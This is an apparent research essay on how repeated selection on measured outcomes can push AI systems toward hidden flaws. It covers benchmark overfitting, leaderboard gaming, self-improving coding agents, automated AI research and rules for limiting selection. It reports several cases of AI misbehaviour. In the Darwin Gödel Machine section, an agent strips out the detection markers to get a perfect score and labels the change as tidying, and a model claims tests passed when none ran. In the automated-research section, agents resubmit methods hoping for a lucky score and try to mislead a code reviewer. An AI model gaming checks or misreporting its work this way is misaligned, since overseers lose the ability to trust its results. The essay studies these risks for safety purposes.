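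In a later experiment, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval learned from past behaviour. It trained simple statistical classifiers on recorded attempts at the game to predict whether a move belonged to intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what was intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. In the original data, an agent trained using MONA with perfect approval did what was intended 99.9 per cent of the time without hacking, while an agent given ordinary training hacked 91.5 per cent of the time.

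This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The classifiers also learned from examples that identified hacking. The coding company's reviewers wouldn't have such examples for a trick they had never recognised. Heath did not test approval based on simulated outcomes, so the less safe half of the range remains largely untested.

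General experience is the least worrying source of knowledge about results. An engineer who learned over twenty years that untested changes cause crashes would score the coding agent nearly the same way whatever happened to its latest customer. Most of that experience also came from software written by people with no connection to the agent, so the agent's tricks could not have shaped it.

That may change as reviewers spend more of their careers with AI-written code. After several years at the coding company, a reviewer's idea of good error handling may come mostly from earlier versions of the agent, including any that hid errors successfully. The company could keep some reviewers who work mainly on other software and don't see its customer results, then compare their scores with those of the regular reviewers. If the two groups increasingly disagree about the same proposals, the developers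 should find out what the regular reviewers have come to prefer.

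## Whether weak selection accumulates over many rounds

Each quarterly review applies at most three bits of selection to the coding agent, which is too few to make a rare flaw likely. Three years of reviews apply at most 36 bits. Those bits could add up to a strong push towards one habit or remain twelve unrelated nudges, depending on what the company carries over from one quarter to the next.

### When small choices add up

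If the company discards everything after each review and trains eight new models from the same pretrained model with the same recipes, selection never accumulates, because the twelfth winner is just the best of eight, like the first. A habit can grow over rounds only if something carries it into the next one, such as copied parameters, a recipe, a revised guideline or a training set that includes the winner's code.

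The next candidates also have to resemble the last winner while differing from one another. Developers can't select among eight exact copies of it, and they would have to start over if none of the eight kept its habits. The reviews have to keep favouring the same qualities, too. If customers care most about speed in one quarter and price in the next, one review may undo the effect of the last.

An invented example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose that hiding errors really well takes six changes, each of which works only once the earlier ones are in place. The agent might shorten its error messages, then reword them, then move them to a file that customers seldom open, and so on. One in ten candidates built from a model with the earlier changes acquires the next one, and later training never removes it. A model trained from scratch has all six with a probability of one in a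 million. The company trains 96 candidates over twelve quarters, and its chance of getting a model with all six changes depends heavily on how it runs the reviews:

| How the company runs its reviews | Chance of all six changes within twelve quarters |
|---|---|
| Trains eight models from scratch each quarter | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Builds on the last survivor, which it picks at random | about 1 in 1,800 |
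| Builds on the last winner; a coin toss decides whether bug reports or something unrelated settle the review | 18% |
| Builds on the last winner; bug reports settle every review | 78% |

In the last case, at least one of the eight candidates has the next change in 57 per cent of quarters, so six changes take between ten and eleven quarters on average. Each review applies at most three bits of selection, and each candidate takes at most one small step.

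The 78 per cent chance depends on every step reducing bug reports. If only the finished trick reduced them, reviews would be no better than random picks until the last step, and the chance would fall below half a per cent. A developer who recognised the habit after three changes could also undo all of them by restoring a version from before the first.

### The two bounds after twelve reviews

Under the amplification bound, one review can make a property at most eight times as likely as its base rate. When each review builds on the last, these factors multiply, so twelve reviews can make the property up to 8¹² (about 7×10¹⁰) times as likely. The base rate here is the chance that the property would appear after the same number of rounds of random picks. For a flaw with a base rate of one in a million, the maximum probability reaches 26 per cent after six quarterly reviews. After seven, the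 calculated maximum exceeds 100 per cent, so the bound no longer limits the flaw's probability.

Russo and Zou's limit on how far the winner's score can mislead grows only with the square root of the number of bits. For one choice among eight models, the limit is about 2σ, where σ measures the noise in each score. Twelve such choices carry twelve times as many bits but raise the limit only to about 7σ.

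The first number grows enormously while the second barely changes because the first measures how much likelier a rare thing becomes, and the second measures how far a score is from the average. If scores follow a normal distribution, they become rare very quickly as they move away from the average. A score that only one model in 70 billion would reach is less than 7σ above the average, so selection strong enough to make such a model likely still moves the score by less than 7σ.

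The 7σ limit applies to an error of fixed spread, such as luck with one group of customers whose records the company reuses every quarter. If the company scores each quarter's models on new customers, luck from earlier quarters doesn't carry over, and the limit stays at about 2σ. But a model keeps its tricks from one quarter to the next, so the points it gains from them can accumulate. If σ is instead the spread in those points among one quarter's candidates, each review can add about 2σ to the last winner's total, and twelve reviews can add about 24σ. The formula gives the same answer when its σ is the spread among unselected models after twelve rounds of random changes, which is larger than the spread in one quarter.

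Both bounds are upper limits, and selection will usually fall well short of them. In the six-step example, selection on bug reports makes the full habit about 1,450 times as likely as random picks do, while the amplification bound allows a factor nearly fifty million times larger than that. A habit comes close to the amplification bound only if it is rare among the candidates and wins nearly every time it appears. The 24σ bound is also too high for most cases. With normally distributed scores, the best of eight averages 1.4σ above the mean, and only part of that comes from tricks. If tricks account for a tenth of the variance in scores, and real quality and luck for the rest, the average gain from tricks is about 0.45σ a review, or 5σ in three years.

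After a few years, then, enough selection could accumulate to produce a bad result. How likely that is depends on which behavior the reviews select for.

### Natural selection or domestication

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that selection pressures will push AI systems towards selfishness. It starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, some kinds survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring resemble their parents. AI development meets all three when companies use many different agents, keep the ones that do best, and copy their rivals' most successful designs.

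Hendrycks expects competition to favour agents with weak constraints. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can and more, so it does better whenever breaking the law helps it. He thinks that deception and power-seeking spread for the same reason, even if no developer wants them, and that a few careful developers can't prevent this because less careful ones will outcompete them. The argument doesn't assume that AIs are malicious. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates it and calls any trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand.

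Hendrycks points out that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on how long they take. On this account, twelve quarterly reviews apply as much selection as twelve weekly ones. A slow outer loop protects the company only because fewer reviews take place before something else changes.

*The Selfish Machine?* (Boudry and Friederich, 2024) replies that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Blind selection favours selfishness because survival is the only criterion. When people choose which animals to breed, or which AI systems to copy and sell, the outcome depends on what those people want. Boudry and Friederich still warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe", because breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for lethality.

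They also doubt that AI development accumulates small changes as biological evolution does. Companies borrow features from each other and replace whole designs at once, whereas natural selection works best on slight variations passed down a line of descent. Similarly, the coding company's system would lose some of its accumulated habits whenever the company switched to a new pretrained model.

They also think competition needn't erode safety. Airlines and nuclear reactor makers compete, and both technologies have become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. But plane crashes are obvious, while a customer whose software fails silently may not notice, or may blame something else, so the market punishes those errors much less reliably.

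Boudry and Friederich argue that a truly evolutionary account of deception would need each generation of models to be slightly more deceptive than the last, without ever provoking the designers to select against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. The six-step example suggests a possible reason, because developers who judge models by bug reports may reward each step for as long as they don't recognise it. OpenAI responded more slowly to GG than to HH, which shows that a mild fault can escape correction for months, though that was one step and not a long build-up.

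The two sides also mean different things by selfishness. Boudry and Friederich mean that an AI has its own continued existence as an unconditional goal. A coding agent can hide errors without having that goal. So even if their argument is right about machines that want to dominate people, the coding company's product could still become steadily better at concealing its mistakes.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes close to this position. It too argues that nothing in the selection of AI favours a desire for control, because people select AI for being useful. It predicts that this selection will produce sycophancy, and warns of chatbots that confirm people's unrealistic beliefs and unhealthy emotions. The update that produced HH fits this prediction well.

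Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have since argued against domestication. Their *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does, and considers both risky. Their later *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that people can judge increasingly complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures.

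In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by how they looked and behaved without knowing any genetics. His paper with Friederich, however, describes how breeders who didn't understand heredity sometimes produced poisonous crops when a dormant gene became active again, as often happened with potatoes.

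Müller and colleagues also object that people have bred animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. People select AI, they argue, for cognitive capacity, and humans control animals largely because humans have more of it. Boudry quotes this objection in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and replies that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program gains nothing by misleading its developers about who won. Boudry also argues that AI companies retrain models that appear to deceive people, so deception currently lowers a model's chances of survival. This is a better reply, but it applies only to deception that the companies detect.

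Both sides accept that repeated human choices can transform what people select, as dog breeding shows. The two sides disagree about the direction of the change, which in a quarterly review depends on what is measured as much as on what anyone wants. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". The coding company, for example, wants reliable software but selects for fewer complaints.

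Some traits also need many more generations to evolve than others. Boudry thinks a drive for dominance would take thousands of generations of blind selection. At four reviews a year, a thousand generations take 250 years. A habit of hiding errors that evolves in six easy steps takes less than three years. A slow outer loop therefore protects much better against an elaborate new drive than against a simple habit that is rewarded from the start.

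### How a series of choices can spoil a test

Machine learning offers a better record than dog or potato breeding of what happens when people select on one measure for years. Researchers train image classifiers on one set of pictures and compare them on another, the test set. They publish the models that do well, and other researchers build on those. By 2021, tens of thousands of papers had used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that its creators had not updated since 2012.

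Adaptive selection, in which people choose the next candidates based on how earlier ones scored, can mislead far more than a single choice among finished candidates. Suppose somebody takes a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions on a subject they know nothing about. If they submit 1,000 lists of random answers and report the best score, they will get about 51.6 per cent. But they can also use the 1,000 scores to construct one more list. They reverse all the answers in every list that scored below half, then answer each question as the majority of the lists do. Each score contains a little information about the correct answers, and the majority vote combines it, so the new list will score about 60 per cent. It will still score 50 per cent on fresh questions.

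Standard statistical theory assumes that researchers fix their hypotheses before they see the data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) began the formal study of what happens when they don't. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021), if people fix t models in advance and test them on N examples, the largest error in any score grows as √(log t / N). If they design each model after seeing the previous scores, it can grow as √(t / N). For 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants, these errors are about 3 and 32 percentage points.

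The larger figure is the worst case, which careful handling of the scores can avoid. Dwork and colleagues showed that an analyst can get accurate answers to a number of adaptive questions that is exponential in the sample size. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) explains such methods in terms of stability, which roughly means that no single example has much influence on the answers. It also cites proofs that statistical and computational barriers limit any method.

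*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a remedy for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its algorithm gives an entrant a new score only when a submission beats that entrant's previous best. The random guesser would learn very little from it, because only seven or eight of the 1,000 lists would set a new record. Blum and Hardt report that the algorithm withstood practical attacks and worked well on submissions from a real competition.

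### Fresh tests for old benchmarks

Most researchers had no such protection, so by 2019 many suspected that years of progress on the best-known test sets were partly an illusion. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets of 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny pictures. They took images from the original sources, restricted the ImageNet photographs to a similar period, and followed the original labelling instructions. They then tested models from about a decade of research.

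Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the sampling error was about one point.

Recht and colleagues divided the possible causes of the drop into adaptation to the old test pictures, a difference in difficulty between the old and new pictures, and chance. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they came after the most rounds of selection, but they lost the least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of models hardly changed. AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, scored 56.5 per cent on the old ImageNet pictures and 44.0 on the new ones. The best model in the study scored 82.9 and 72.2,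 so its lead over AlexNet was 26 points on the old pictures and 28 on the new ones.

They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they included only the easiest candidate pictures, the models matched their old ImageNet scores almost exactly. Arora and Zhang add that scores fell by a similar amount for methods older than ImageNet, which nobody could have tuned to it.

Because the new pictures differed in difficulty, the experiment could have missed a small amount of overfitting that all the models shared. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, allows a cleaner comparison because the public and hidden parts of each competition's test data come from the same source. Arora and Zhang report that in 2019 Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

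Smaller searches are less consistently safe. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalysed automated searches for the best settings of a learning algorithm. About 40 per cent of the searches ended with settings that did worse on new data than settings ranked first earlier in the same search.

### How many bits the researchers' choices carried

Arora and Zhang explain the good results by estimating how much information about the test set a published model could contain. They imagine an expert who knows everything that was known in the field when the test set was created, and nothing since. The number of bits needed to tell this expert how to reproduce a model limits how much information about the test set the model can contain. If these instructions take k bits and the test set has N examples, the error in the test score is at most a constant times √(k/N).

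They wrote such descriptions for two well-known ImageNet models. ResNet-152 took between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted bits in English text and whether they assumed the expert already knew AlexNet. DenseNet-264 took between 362 and 980. These networks have millions of parameters, but the description needs only the method because the expert can recover the parameters by training.

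With 50,000 test pictures, the shortest description of ResNet-152 implies a true error rate of at most 7.4 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent on the test. An answer counts as an error if the right label isn't among the model's five best guesses. The longest description raises the limit to 9.5 per cent. The amplification bound would be useless at 426 bits, but the limit on the score remains informative because it grows with the square root of the number of bits and shrinks as the test set gets larger. Arora and Zhang's figures are also upper limits, since much of each description may not depend on the test set.

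Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this explanation on AI agents doing machine-learning research. One agent developed a method using repeated scores on a validation set, and another had to reproduce the result from a very short summary, without access to that set. In one case, an agent had made about 30 unusual choices in designing a small language model. Five fresh agents matched its performance from a 16-token summary, but not from an 8-token one. Across eight datasets, 32-token summaries were largely sufficient. In another experiment, agents that learned only whether each new model beat the previous best, which is one bit per attempt, did at least as well as agents that saw full scores.

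The same agents could also overfit badly. When Bertran and colleagues gave them access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the result on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. These false gains disappeared when fresh agents worked from short summaries, because a few words can describe a real improvement but are usually too few to describe how to exploit the peculiarities of particular examples.

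This supports the claim that low bandwidth adds safety, at least against being misled by luck. If the coding company told its recipe writers only whether each model beat the previous one, they could learn what worked without learning much about individual customers.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Evidence from a chatbot leaderboard is less reassuring. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public type a question, read anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models. It reports that an undisclosed policy let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

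Keeping the best of 27 applies at most 4.8 bits of selection. If all 27 were equally good and their scores contained normally distributed noise, the winner's score would be too high by about two standard deviations of that noise, on average. Singh and colleagues report that picking the best-scoring version inflates a company's position, which they confirmed both in simulations and in a live test with their own models.

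Besides scores, the companies received data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with openly available parameters together got less than a third. In a controlled experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. By itself, that increase shows only that training on Arena data helps a model answer similar questions. Singh and colleagues go further and conclude that companies are overfitting to the site instead of improving their models in general.

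Singh and colleagues have a stake in the matter, since several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals' models. They acknowledge that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. In December 2024 the organisers published a policy that committed them to showing models at consistent rates, which Singh and colleagues believe their enquiries partly prompted. Singh and colleagues report that disparities continued, and they want the site to publish every score and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

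The ImageNet and Arena findings are compatible. On ImageNet, accuracy improved by more than 20 points over the years, so a point or two of luck could hardly change the ranking. The top scores on a chatbot leaderboard are much closer together, so an advantage of 2σ can decide which company comes first. Recht and colleagues also tested published methods with public code, whereas the Arena's rules let companies withhold poor results and didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

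The tests also differ in what they measure. ImageNet scores a classifier against labels that stay the same whatever the classifier outputs. An Arena score depends on what people like, so a model can earn votes by pleasing them without giving better answers. The coding company is more like the Arena than like ImageNet, because it compares unreleased models, scores them by customers' reactions and reads the detailed complaints.

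### Where overfitting and deception part ways

A model that overfits a test set does well on those examples and worse on new ones from the same source. Recht and colleagues looked for that drop, and so did the Kaggle study. Deceptive habits don't necessarily cause one. If the coding company uses bug reports from one group of customers to pick a model, and that model hides error messages, a fresh group will file few bug reports too. The model will score well again because the score accurately measures bug reports, which are a poor measure of its errors.

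The argument from short descriptions fails for the same reason. "Hide the error messages" is only four words, yet a fresh agent given that summary could reproduce the low number of bug reports, so the gain would count as genuine under Bertran and colleagues' method. Low bandwidth makes it hard to exploit thousands of accidental details about particular customers, but it doesn't rule out a short trick that works on nearly all of them.

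A schemer that recognised tests would be even harder to detect this way, because it would do equally well on the old and new test sets. The models in the benchmark studies also couldn't influence the answers they were scored against, whereas a coding agent affects what its customers notice and therefore report.

Still, repeated selection on a score does not always ruin what it selects. Researchers made thousands of choices using the same ImageNet test set, and the resulting models were much better at recognising new pictures because the labels were close to what the researchers cared about. If the coding company chose its models by counting crashes in independent server logs, the same process could make its agent more reliable each year. The agent could still exploit any remaining gap between the logs and real reliability.

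To find out what effect its customer reviews have over many rounds, the company could keep a second line of models alongside the product. It would use the same recipes and reviewers for that line, but pick each quarter's survivor at random and never sell it. After two or three years, it could give both lines practice projects with planted faults. If the commercial line reported clearly fewer of the faults, the customer reviews would be the likely cause. If both reported equally few, the developers should look at the approval process or the pretrained model, since random selection applies no outcome pressure. With only one line of each kind, a difference could easily be due to chance, so the company would need several of each for a firm answer, and each line would cost about as much to train as the product.

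## What changes when AI systems run the outer loop

The coding company's quarterly review is slow because people need months to train eight models and see how customers fare with them. It carries few bits because the developers can compare only eight models, and it involves human judgment because a developer chooses among them. Process supervision doesn't require the review to have any of these features. The company could let AI agents write the recipes, run the comparisons and revise the guidelines while the inner loop kept rewarding approved steps.

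Suppose the agents make 64 variants of the current product each night, test them on simulated customers and keep the one with the fewest bug reports. Choosing one of 64 applies six bits of selection, so six nights apply 36 bits, as much as three years of quarterly reviews. In the earlier example of a habit that takes six changes, the quarterly company had a 78 per cent chance of acquiring the whole habit in three years, while the nightly company has a 99 per cent chance of acquiring it in six nights.

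The feedback also gets richer. A developer might read a few hundred incident reports in a quarter, but agents can read every log from every variant and use what they find the next night. That leaves a developer one day to understand the winning variant before the next round starts.

Even when AI systems run the outer loop, real customers still take weeks to run into a bug and two years to discover that their software is hard to maintain. A loop that runs every night has to use a faster substitute, such as simulated customers. Automation therefore speeds up selection for whatever the agents can measure overnight, but evidence of slow harms arrives no sooner than before.

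### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test and built a coding agent that improves itself by trial and selection.

The first agent was a language model plus code that gave it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that scored well and have few working offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. Each new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest agents attempt a larger set.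 The archive keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly. The language model's parameters never change, so all the selection acts on code that people can read.

The share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a test built from real software repositories, rose from 20 to 50 per cent over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. At four reviews a year, the coding company would need 20 years for as many rounds. Pass/fail results on 60 tasks can carry up to 60 bits per agent, so the run could feed back thousands of bits, not counting the logs.

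Most of the gain seems to have been real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9 per cent of tasks on Polyglot, a different programming test, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. It also did much better than the original when researchers swapped in other language models. Its improvements were sensible, such as editing part of a file instead of overwriting all of it.

But the archive removes one protection. If only the finished six-step trick reduced bug reports, a company that always kept its best model would have no reason to keep the half-finished versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps versions that aren't its best. Twice in the ancestry of its best agent, a new version scored worse than its parent, and later versions built on it anyway. A harmful trick that needs an intermediate step with no immediate benefit could survive in the same way.

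In a separate run of 150 rounds, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix a fault in the language model, which sometimes wrote a made-up tool call and its result as plain text. In one log, the model wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers' code added markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool call. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 2, hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

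One agent scored 1.67 without cheating. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications to the original, because it had removed the markers, which left nothing for the check to detect. A comment in its code described the change as a switch to a "structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. No person took part in scoring the agents, so a rule that simply kept the highest-scoring agent would have selected the one that cheated. Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming was less common when the checking code was hidden from the agents, but the check still depended on markers that the agents could edit.

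In this system, people fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents let agents edit their own self-modification procedure. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole clade (the agent and its descendants). Such an outer loop can credit an agent for results that come generations later, a much longer horizon than that of a quarterly review.

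### How far the laboratories have moved

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is level 4 on the research organisation Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5, where no person is involved.

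Anthropic built this measure and used Claude to apply it. Globaia, a website that compiles figures on AI, reports that Claude's ratings of 378 kinds of task exactly matched those of staff 59 per cent of the time. Two staff members agreed exactly with each other only 35 per cent of the time, so the levels may be hard to tell apart. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, had earlier criticised a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, partly for its sample size and question framing. The new measure relies on work records instead, so not all of that criticism applies.

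The 26 per cent covers research work in general, much of which is unrelated to choosing among models. Epoch AI's own ratings of typical practice are more informative about the outer loop. Globaia reports that AI already leads on those ratings in writing code, generating training data, launching runs and reviewing code, while people still choose what to work on and decide what ships. The final choice among candidates is therefore one of the least automated steps, but AI does much of the work that produces them.

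OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation. The company announced that it now had an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which results to pursue and which systems to deploy.

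In some places, people already check only a small share of what AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people see about 50 of those. According to Globaia, the monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so a person sees roughly one in one to two million through this route. A separate monitor blocked about 21,000 actions that month, and people review each of those within a week. These systems look for misconduct such as an agent copying a model's parameters, so they would probably miss a recipe that made a product slightly better at hiding errors.

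METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026 and published its findings in November. According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI, which contributes mainly by helping human researchers. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

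None of these figures counts rounds of selection or bits of feedback from results, so they don't show how much outcome pressure has grown. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that would track whether oversight is keeping up. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that the evidence currently comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures.

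### Automated researchers that fix alignment failures

An automated outer loop can also select for safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour, receive its scores on three to five public benchmarks, and share the result for the other agents to build on.

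Each best result was the top score among roughly 150 methods. The coding company would take nearly five years to test that many at eight models a quarter. The search favored methods with lucky scores to some extent, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If all 150 were equally good and the noise in their scores were normally distributed, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high.

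Two further tests checked whether the gains were real. The first was a held-out benchmark for each fault. The agents never saw it, and the operating system blocked their access to its data. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a second test that had played no part in any choice. They used Petri, an automated audit that tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault and conversation length, and they also worked on larger models.

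This is good evidence that fast, repeated selection on measured results can produce real improvements in safety. It probably mattered a lot that the agents had to satisfy several dissimilar benchmarks at once, because selection on a single benchmark didn't produce a general improvement. But beating an untrained model is a weak test, and the study covers only faults that people already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

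A second experiment came closer to real product development. Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But this time the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check.

The agents sometimes cheated. Another monitor, also an AI, flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer that approves each method's code. That reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents, so it may have shared their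 blind spots. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to evade detection and that a more determined agent could do worse.

The study also shows why a company might remove people from the loop. Starting the agents from an experienced researcher's idea didn't improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

### Keeping the outer loop narrow by rule

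Defenders can reply that a company could automate all this work and still limit outcome pressure by turning the old practical limits into rules. A computer can enforce a limit on test results more consistently than a busy team can.

Suppose the company lets the evaluator tell the agents only whether a new model beats the old one, and at most k times. By the counting argument of Dwork and colleagues, these answers can make a flaw at most 2^k times as likely as its base rate. To keep the chance of a flaw with a base rate of one in a million below 1 per cent, the company can allow no more than 13 answers for as long as the agents keep building on the same line of models.

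Lucky scores are much easier to guard against. On a test with 10,000 cases, luck typically shifts a percentage score by half a point at most. Under Russo and Zou's bound, even 100 yes-or-no answers would then inflate the final score by at most about six points on average.

Thirteen answers would be a severe restriction, since the Darwin Gödel Machine had 80 rounds and Chen and colleagues' agents scored about 150 methods. Making each answer less detailed may have little effect, because Bertran and colleagues' agents did at least as well with one bit per attempt as with full scores. Restricting what agents can learn from each other may hinder them more. Chen and colleagues' five agents closed 23.3 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy when they could read one another's results and 17.1 per cent when they could not, though each figure comes from a single run.

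Capping how often agents can consult the official test does little about flaws that are already common. The cap also doesn't apply to imitations of the test, so agents that build a good one can consult it as often as they like.

Sealed tests are already used outside the laboratories. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes an index of model performance, recently gave more weight to private test sets to prevent gaming. The main drawback is that a sealed test becomes less useful as its results guide later attempts, and a nightly loop could use up tests faster than people can write them. Sealing a test also doesn't protect the equipment around it, as the missing markers showed, and people can't write a test for a fault they haven't thought of.

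Human sign-off takes a lot of reviewers' time. If a person needed two hours to understand each of 150 methods, reviewing two days of the agents' work would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks. Anthropic already has a milder form of this problem. Its report *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck.

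The company could save time by reviewing only the winner and its ancestors. The agent that removed the markers was two modifications away from the original, so a person could have caught it by reviewing two sets of changes instead of more than a hundred agents. The reviewer would also need to know how many candidates the agents had tried, since a high score means less after 150 attempts than after three. The reviewer should read the code itself, because the agents' summary could be misleading. Chen and colleagues' agents had to describe each method before they saw its results, and a monitor checked the description against the code. That makes it harder to invent a reason afterwards, but a person still has to judge whether the reason is good.

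A rule also has to cover enough of the company's work. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its unreleased flagship model, because of the model's possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the affected training workloads used 59.2 per cent less computing power on Astra-class models, but about 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. If the coding company capped test queries only for its main product, its agents could run the same experiments on a smaller model and apply the best recipe to the main product.

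People at these companies can still stop the process. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It is harder to know whether a company follows a less visible rule, such as a limit on queries, when a competitor is catching up. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data similar to what its employees have. Evaluators with that access could count the queries and trace the winning model's ancestry.

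## Whether the strength of selection is what matters most

A cap on test queries limits how much selection a company applies. The cap is worth having only if the amount of selection is what makes outcome pressure dangerous, and there are at least four views on that question.

Defenders of weak pressure assume that the amount of selection matters most, so three bits a quarter can do little harm and a million bits can do a lot. A second view is that the kind of selection matters most. Discarding a model that fails a test leaves the other models unchanged, while training moves a model's parameters towards the nearest way of passing. A third view is that it matters most what people select for, since choosing on independent crash logs would improve a coding agent, while choosing on bug reports could corrupt it. A fourth view is that the models' existing goals matter most. If every candidate already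 has its own goal of being deployed, any review will pick a model with that goal.

All four factors matter to some degree, and we can compare them by changing one while holding the others fixed. Suppose 10 per cent of the coding company's candidates hide errors. The review compares eight candidates and keeps the one with the fewest bug reports, which is always one that hides errors if any of the eight do.

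| Change to the review | Chance that the winner hides errors |
|---|---|
| No change | 57% |
| Four candidates instead of eight | 34% |
| A measure that hiding errors doesn't affect | 10% |
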